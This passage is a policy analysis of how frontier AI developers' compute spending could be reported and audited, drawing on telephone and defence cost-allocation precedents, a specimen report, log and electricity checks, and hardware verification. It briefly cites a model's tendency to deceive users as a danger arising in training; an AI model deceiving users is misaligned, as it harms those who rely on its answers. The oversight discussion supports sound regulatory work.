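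The test could also cover too much as compute gets cheaper. At the price Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4, 10^26 operations cost about $100 million. If that cost fell to $10 million, a grocer with $40 billion of revenue would have the heavier duties for a fairly cheap model, while a start-up with the same model would not. SB 1047's cost floor would have excluded both companies' models. As *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains, the floor kept the bill from extending to cheap models, though it could also have excluded dangerous ones.

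Almost every diversified company exceeds the revenue threshold, so in practice whether the law applies depends on the threshold of 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan's objections to single-model thresholds therefore still apply to these laws, although they consider it a sensible intermediate step to combine a model-based trigger with duties for the whole company.

Outsiders also find the compute threshold much harder to check than the revenue threshold. CSIS notes that in May 2026 Epoch AI listed only three models above 10^26 operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. CSIS concluded that the state laws would in practice cover xAI and OpenAI. Google had no models on the list, probably because developers publish so little about recent models. Anyone can confirm that Alphabet's revenue exceeds $500 million, but outsiders can't confirm that a particular Gemini model exceeded 10^26 operations.

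When New York dropped its cost test, it removed a reason for developers to calculate their training costs. The new office in charge of the law may consider further reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency, so it could conceivably ask for those costs, though the amended law doesn't require it to.

### The case for regulating models or uses

The best argument for a compute threshold is that the operations in a final training run are easier to check, and harder to manipulate, than the share of a research budget that goes to frontier AI. If the aim is to have certain models tested before release, it makes sense to identify those models directly, since a company that spends $5 billion a year may release many harmless models.

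A model-based law can also cover a dangerous model from a small developer. The EU's law does this best, because the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold after considering factors such as its size, training data, test results and number of users. California's governor gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. His objection applies at least as strongly to a billion-dollar spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach might not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to many developers behind the frontier.

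Use-based laws regulate what people do with AI, such as deciding who gets a loan or a job. They leave developers freer to experiment, and they suit harms that depend on where and how AI is used. For example, a model that cost little to develop can hurt thousands of people by wrongly rejecting insurance claims. Use-based laws also don't depend on compute or spending, so a corporate group's cost allocation cannot affect whether they apply.

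Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection to use-based rules is that users cannot detect or fix a danger that arose in training, such as a model's tendency to deceive them. They also warn that these rules can burden far more people. Under a Texas bill, HB 1709, a company that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. This is a good reason to draft use-based laws narrowly, but not to abandon them, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some are justified. A spending threshold is better for choosing which developers a regulator should watch closely than for judging whether a bank or hospital is using a model safely.

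## What report would reveal the spending, and how could it be checked?

Governments have made integrated companies separate their costs before. American and British regulators required it of telephone companies, and the Pentagon requires it of arms makers whose factories also serve other customers. In each case, enforcing the rules for allocating costs was harder than writing them.

### Telephone companies in America

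By the 1980s, American telephone companies were selling unregulated services such as voice mail over the same wires and switches as ordinary calls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated interstate calls, feared that the companies would make telephone customers cover the costs of the new services.

At first the FCC made companies put the new services in separate subsidiaries with their own staff, offices and computers. According to *Controlling Cross-Subsidy Between Regulated and Competitive Services* (1987), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, the FCC dropped this rule in 1986 because separation was inefficient and held back new services. An equivalent rule today would make Alphabet give Google DeepMind its own chips. That would make the cost easy to see, but Search could not use the chips when a training run ended.

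The FCC relied on cost allocation instead. Its rules, reproduced in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Allocation of Costs*, required an "attributable cost method" and set the price the regulated business charged the unregulated one. Each large company wrote a manual explaining how it divided its costs, and the FCC approved it. The company hired an accounting firm to audit the results every year and reported its costs and revenues to an FCC database called ARMIS.

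GAO's *FCC’s Oversight Efforts to Control Cross-Subsidization* (1993) reports that FCC staff reviewed 17 of the accounting firms' audits for 1990 and found problems in 15, including 13 in which the firm had not properly examined dealings with affiliates. The FCC's own on-site auditors found more than $300 million of wrongly allocated costs that the firms had not reported. At one company, employees had recorded their time incorrectly for three years, which added about $130 million in costs to the regulated side. The accounting firm knew how employees recorded their time and thought the method complied with the rules.

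The FCC had only 14 auditors for this work. They could examine each part of each company's accounts about once every 18 years, but the FCC could not fine a company for a misallocation more than five years old. The head of the audit team thought he needed 46 auditors to cover just the most important areas every five years. GAO pointed out that more auditors would cost taxpayers almost nothing, because the FCC could charge the companies for audits.

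The database was also disappointing. Companies grouped their costs differently and changed their methods during the year, so the FCC could compare only broad totals. Its one clear success came after the FCC deregulated wiring inside homes. Regulated costs should have fallen, and when the database showed that they hadn't, auditors visited and found over $200 million in misallocated costs. A regulator could make a similar comparison for AI, and audit any group that announced a much larger model but reported no more development compute.

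The largest companies eventually no longer had to file the reports. In April 2008 the FCC conditionally released AT&T from some of the allocation rules (*Petition of AT&T Inc. For Forbearance*, 2008), and in September it extended the relief to Verizon and Qwest. In a statement published with the September order (FCC, 2008), a commissioner explained that competition had made the reports less necessary and that the companies' competitors did not have to file them.

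Companies that attached their cables to telephone poles lost the cost data they had used to check the rent. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2008) warned that without the data, these companies would have little ability to question what the telephone companies charged.

### BT's regulatory accounts

BT, the former British telephone monopoly, owns a network that it uses and also rents to competitors. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, requires BT to publish separate annual accounts showing the revenue, costs and return on capital of each regulated market. These accounts include BT's sales to its own businesses, which its consolidated accounts leave out. Under a similar rule, a group would report how much computing its AI laboratory buys from its data-centre subsidiary.

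An accounting firm audits these accounts, but the value of the audit depends on the kind of opinion the firm gives. Auditors have given two kinds on BT's figures. In one, they confirm that the figures "fairly present" the results, while in the other they confirm only that BT "properly prepared" the figures using its stated methods, which can be true even if the methods are poor.

For years BT had wide freedom to choose those methods. In 2012 Ofcom corrected some of the cost data BT had supplied and ordered it to repay about £95 million to competitors it had overcharged for high-speed business lines. In 2014 Ofcom took more control over how BT prepared the accounts and required it to give notice of changes in method. A review the following year still found that some of BT's allocation rules charged too much overhead to regulated services.

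### American defence contracts

The American government often pays defence contractors their costs plus a fee, so a contractor gains by charging the government for overheads that belong to its work for other customers. The Cost Accounting Standards are meant to prevent this. A large contractor has to file a statement describing how it measures and allocates costs, then follow that statement consistently. If the contractor chooses to change its method, the government can refuse to pay any resulting increase in costs. That makes it riskier to change an allocation key to improve the figures.

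When a contractor cannot link headquarters costs to any particular business, the standards may also require it to divide them by formula. Each business's portion is the average of its shares of the group's payroll, revenue and assets. An AI laboratory with 5% of the payroll, no revenue and 40% of the assets would bear 15% of these costs. The formula would be a reasonable way to divide the chief executive's salary, but a bad way to divide chip time, which a company can meter.

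The Defense Contract Audit Agency, a government body, audits the contractors' cost submissions, which are not public. Using public auditors avoids the problem of companies choosing and paying their own, but it did not guarantee good work. In 2009 Congress's audit office found serious deficiencies in 65 of the 69 audits and related assignments it examined. By 2011 the agency also had a backlog of around 25,000 cost submissions.

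### Four possible reports

An AI company could report its spending on frontier compute in at least four ways.

| Report | What it reveals | Cost to prepare | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra line in the segment note | One dollar figure a year | Low | Charge idle time or shared projects to another activity |
| Accelerator-hours by purpose | The split between development, serving and idle time | Moderate | Label development as serving, or buy data from outside |
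| Itemised development-cost report | Where the money went and how the company counted it | High | Stretch the exemptions and estimates |
| Confidential return to a regulator | Whatever the regulator asks for, but nothing to the public | High, for both sides | Count on the regulator having too few auditors |

The simplest option is an extra line in the segment note. At Alphabet, it would separate computing from the salaries, legal costs and philanthropy in the group-level loss. The company's auditors already examine the note, so they would have to check one more figure rather than a new report. But a single figure leaves the company many choices, such as which business to charge for idle chips. The line would also leave out private companies such as ByteDance.

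A table of accelerator-hours avoids arguments about depreciation, transfer prices and rent. For example, it would have shown how much of the increase in Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026 came from more computing and how much came from higher prices. A company would have to list hours by type of chip, because an hour on a new chip can do several times the work of an hour on an old one. The table's main gap would be services bought from other companies. If a developer paid another company $200 million to generate training data, the developer's table would not include the chip-hours used.

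*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends measuring both cost and compute, because a developer knows what it paid for an outside service even if it cannot tell how much compute the supplier used, and because human-written data can be expensive but need hardly any compute.

They also propose the third design, an itemised report that an auditor can check, in which the developer justifies each estimate and exemption. This would make the report harder to game, because a company would have to put any weak excuse in writing. One of their exemptions covers work done only to reduce risks to society, but a spending report should still include that work.

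A confidential return to a regulator could contain the most detail, down to individual training runs, without revealing it to competitors. The regulator could publish industry totals, but investors would learn nothing about any particular company. The public would also have to trust that the regulator was reading the returns, which the FCC's experience gives good reason to doubt.

The best arrangement is probably for the company to send the itemised report to a regulator in confidence and publish a one-page summary. Analysts and competitors could spot figures in the summary that look wrong, and the regulator could then check the details.

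### A specimen page

The invented group below sells advertising and cloud services and develops a frontier model. It owns enough chips for 8 billion accelerator-hours a year, the equivalent of about 913,000 chips running all the time. It also rents chips from unrelated suppliers and from an affiliate, controlled by its chairman, that is outside its consolidated accounts.

The first part of its report gives the hours, in billions, and their cost.

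| Purpose | Own chips | Affiliate's chips | Outside suppliers' chips | All hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | $0.50bn |
| Experiments and failed runs | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 | $2.40bn |
| Synthetic data and teacher models | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | $0.70bn |
| Testing and safety work | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | $0.25bn |
| Total frontier development | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.6 | $3.85bn |
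| Other AI research | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | $0.50bn |
| Serving the group's own products | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.7 | $3.70bn |
| Chips rented to customers | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | $2.00bn |
| Idle, reserved for frontier development | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | $0.50bn |
| Other idle time | 1.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.3 | $1.75bn |
| Total | 8.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 9.0 | $12.30bn |
| Cost per hour | $1.25 | $2.00 | $2.50 | $1.37 | |

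The second part explains the method.

| Item | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Allocation key | Accelerator-hours used, by project |
| Own chips | Charged at cost: $8.0bn of depreciation, $0.6bn of energy, and $1.4bn of staff, repairs and networking |
| Charges between subsidiaries | Excluded |
| Affiliate's chips | Charged at the contract price of $2.00 an hour |
| Projects with two purposes | One video dataset, charged half to frontier development and half to other AI research |
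| Interest on leased chips | $0.3bn, recorded in finance costs and not included above |
| Changes since last year | None |

The third part reconciles the total with the group's published income statement.

| | Research and development | Cost of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier development | $3.85bn | $0 |
| Other AI research | $0.50bn | $0 |
| Serving, and chips rented to customers | $0 | $5.70bn |
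| Idle time | $0.50bn | $1.75bn |
| All compute | $4.85bn | $7.45bn |
| Staff and other costs | $15.15bn | $52.55bn |
| Published total | $20.00bn | $60.00bn |

A reader can use the page without accepting the group's treatment of idle time. Frontier development cost $3.85 billion for the hours used, $4.35 billion with the idle hours reserved for it, or about $4.65 billion if every activity bore a proportional share of all idle time. The page also shows that frontier development would have cost about $0.2 billion less if the chairman's company had charged the group $1.25 an hour, the same as the cost of the group's own chips.

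### Checking the hours

The scheduling software's log is the best evidence of what a chip did. A typical log records who started a job, which chips it used, and when it began and ended. An auditor can add up the hours for each project and compare the totals with the report.

The weak point is the project label, because a researcher can choose the wrong one by accident or on instruction. Auditors can check the labels by sampling. Suppose 5% of the hours the group labelled as serving were really frontier development. In the specimen, that would be 135 million hours, worth about $185 million. A random sample of 60 serving hours would have about a 95% chance of including at least one mislabelled hour (1 − 0.95^60). The auditor would still have to recognise it by looking at the code, the team's budget or the model the job produced.

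Logs could also leave out whole clusters, so the auditor needs a separate count of the chips. Purchase invoices, leases and serial numbers show how many the group has, and the auditor can check this list by visiting a few data centres. If the group had 1.1 million working chips, they would have provided about 9.6 billion chip-hours in a year, and the auditor would ask why the report included only 8 billion from the group's own chips. Software can help with the count. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built an optional tool that lets data-centre operators monitor their chips, though the auditor would need some assurance that the operator had connected them all.

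Electricity bills provide a further check from outside the company. Suppose each of the group's chips draws 1.4 kilowatts when busy and 0.4 when idle, including its share of the cooling. With 6.4 billion busy hours and 1.6 billion idle ones, the group's own sites should use about 9.6 billion kilowatt-hours. If 1 billion of the hours reported as idle were used for training, the meters would show about 10.6 billion.

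Electricity use is much less helpful for telling training from serving customers. A large training run can produce distinctive swings in power as thousands of chips pause together to exchange results. But the power use of reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation can look like that of serving.

### Checking the dollars

An accounting firm would then check the cost per hour against the group's ledger, tracing depreciation to the asset register and rent to contracts and payments. The firm could also use the specimen to check published figures against each other. Including reserved idle time, research used 2.8 billion of the 8 billion hours on the group's own chips, so about $2.8 billion of the chips' $8 billion depreciation should be charged to research. If the new American breakdown of expenses showed only $2 billion of depreciation in research, one of the figures would be wrong.

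The firm would need its own limit for errors, because an error of $500 million might be too small to matter in the accounts of a very profitable group but is 13% of the specimen's frontier spending. Error limits were also a problem in the telephone audits. FCC staff reviewed 17 of them and, in 11, found fault with how the accountants had reported the size of error they considered significant.

A regulator also has to decide what kind of opinion it wants from auditors. The FCC's *Independent audits* (2016), a later version of the telephone rules, let companies choose either a financial audit or an examination of their systems and procedures, to be done every two years. An examination of systems would be a sensible start for AI companies, because no official standard yet defines frontier spending. But it might not solve BT's problem, a figure calculated correctly by an unsuitable method.

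### Verification by hardware

Researchers have also looked for ways to verify compute without trusting the company's software. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the weights of the model they are training. The developer would keep a full account of the training run. An inspector could later repeat a few short pieces of the run and check the results against the saved records, which would make a false account hard to construct.

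Most of this work is about enforcing agreements between countries. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six approaches, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower protections. They concluded that the approaches could eventually work together, but that many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested against determined cheating.

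The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a more ambitious plan. Under its proposed treaty, an international body that does not yet exist would track and verify the use of chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts the threshold at clusters equivalent to 16 H100s, so the treaty would cover far more than the frontier developers.

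A perfect system of this kind could prove that a chip had trained a certain model on a certain day, but not whether an experiment was for a frontier model or for advertising, or what each hour of chip time cost. Logs and invoices are cheaper and more informative for a yearly spending report. Hardware checks would be more useful where a government suspects that a company or another country has hidden whole data centres.

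### Will the White House auditors look at compute?

Six companies have already agreed to hire outside auditors, though not to check compute spending. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

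Under the accord, each company is to have four layers of oversight: internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The outside auditor is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord lists risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems, but it does not call for the auditor to examine spending or accelerator-hours.

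The later timetable did not widen the auditors' task. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would hire an auditor by the end of the month "to monitor model safety", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also agreed to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

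The auditors will therefore probably not produce a compute figure, though they may see some of the evidence for one. To check that a company monitors its models during training, an auditor would want a complete list of the large training runs, most obviously from the scheduler's log. That list would also be a good start for counting development hours. But an auditor could complete the safety audit without looking at small experiments, idle chips or costs.

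The public might not see the results anyway. According to the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, the accord sets no qualifications or testing methods for auditors and does not require anyone to publish their reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They could add a record of compute by purpose to those standards, but the accord does not oblige them to.

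California is going further in regulating the auditors themselves. Under laws signed in September 2026, anyone who carries out certain AI audits there must register with the state from 2029 and meet rules on independence, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. These are audits of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. No Californian law requires a report of AI spending, so the audits would not normally cover it, though an auditor might need to check whether a model had passed SB 53's compute threshold.

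The companies would still pay the auditors. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind both laws, has pointed to this as a possible conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The telephone companies also paid their auditors, but the FCC could ban an audit firm that did poor work. That power and occasional visits by the regulator's own staff would be worth copying.

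### Objections to disclosure

Companies could fairly object that publishing detailed figures quickly would expose trade secrets. Competitors could infer from a sudden rise in final training hours that a new model was coming, and they might learn something about how the company works from the balance between experiments and synthetic data. A yearly report published after a delay of several months would reveal much less, and a company could combine the most sensitive rows in the public version. In the specimen, the public would still see the total for frontier development if the four rows above it went only to the regulator.

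Making only some competitors report would also be unfair, which was part of the case against the telephone rules. Both diversified companies and specialist developers should therefore have to report. Specialists such as Anthropic and OpenAI could prepare their reports more easily because they have less other spending to separate out.

Reporting would be a burden, but probably a small one for companies of this size. *ARMIS*, by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, put the cost of the telephone reports at $11 million a year for AT&T, about 0.01% of its revenue at the time. The same sum would be 0.3% of the specimen group's spending on frontier development. It could cripple a university or a start-up, so any rule would need a minimum size. A company just above that size could use reasonable estimates where it had no detailed records.

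Unclear categories are harder to deal with. GAO called cost allocation "unavoidably subjective" in 1987, and the costs of AI research will be no easier to allocate than those of telephone switches. But an inexact figure can still be useful. If the specimen group moved all of its other AI research into frontier development, the reported amount would rise by 13%, from $3.85 billion to $4.35 billion. The published estimates for Google DeepMind differ by far more than that. The company should list the disputed items separately and use the same method each year, so that readers can at least trust the trend.

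The uncertainty matters near a legal threshold, as it did for the hypothetical retailer. A law could specify the method or let the regulator decide such cases after reviewing the company's work.

Security is a good reason to limit what the public sees. A list of sites, chip types and electrical connections could help a spy or a saboteur, but the specimen doesn't require them. The confidential records are more worrying, because a regulator that collected every company's scheduler logs would be an attractive target for hackers. Auditors could instead read the logs at each company's offices and take away only totals and notes. Monitoring devices attached to the chips would need much more care, since a flaw in one could let an attacker into the machines that hold the model's weights.
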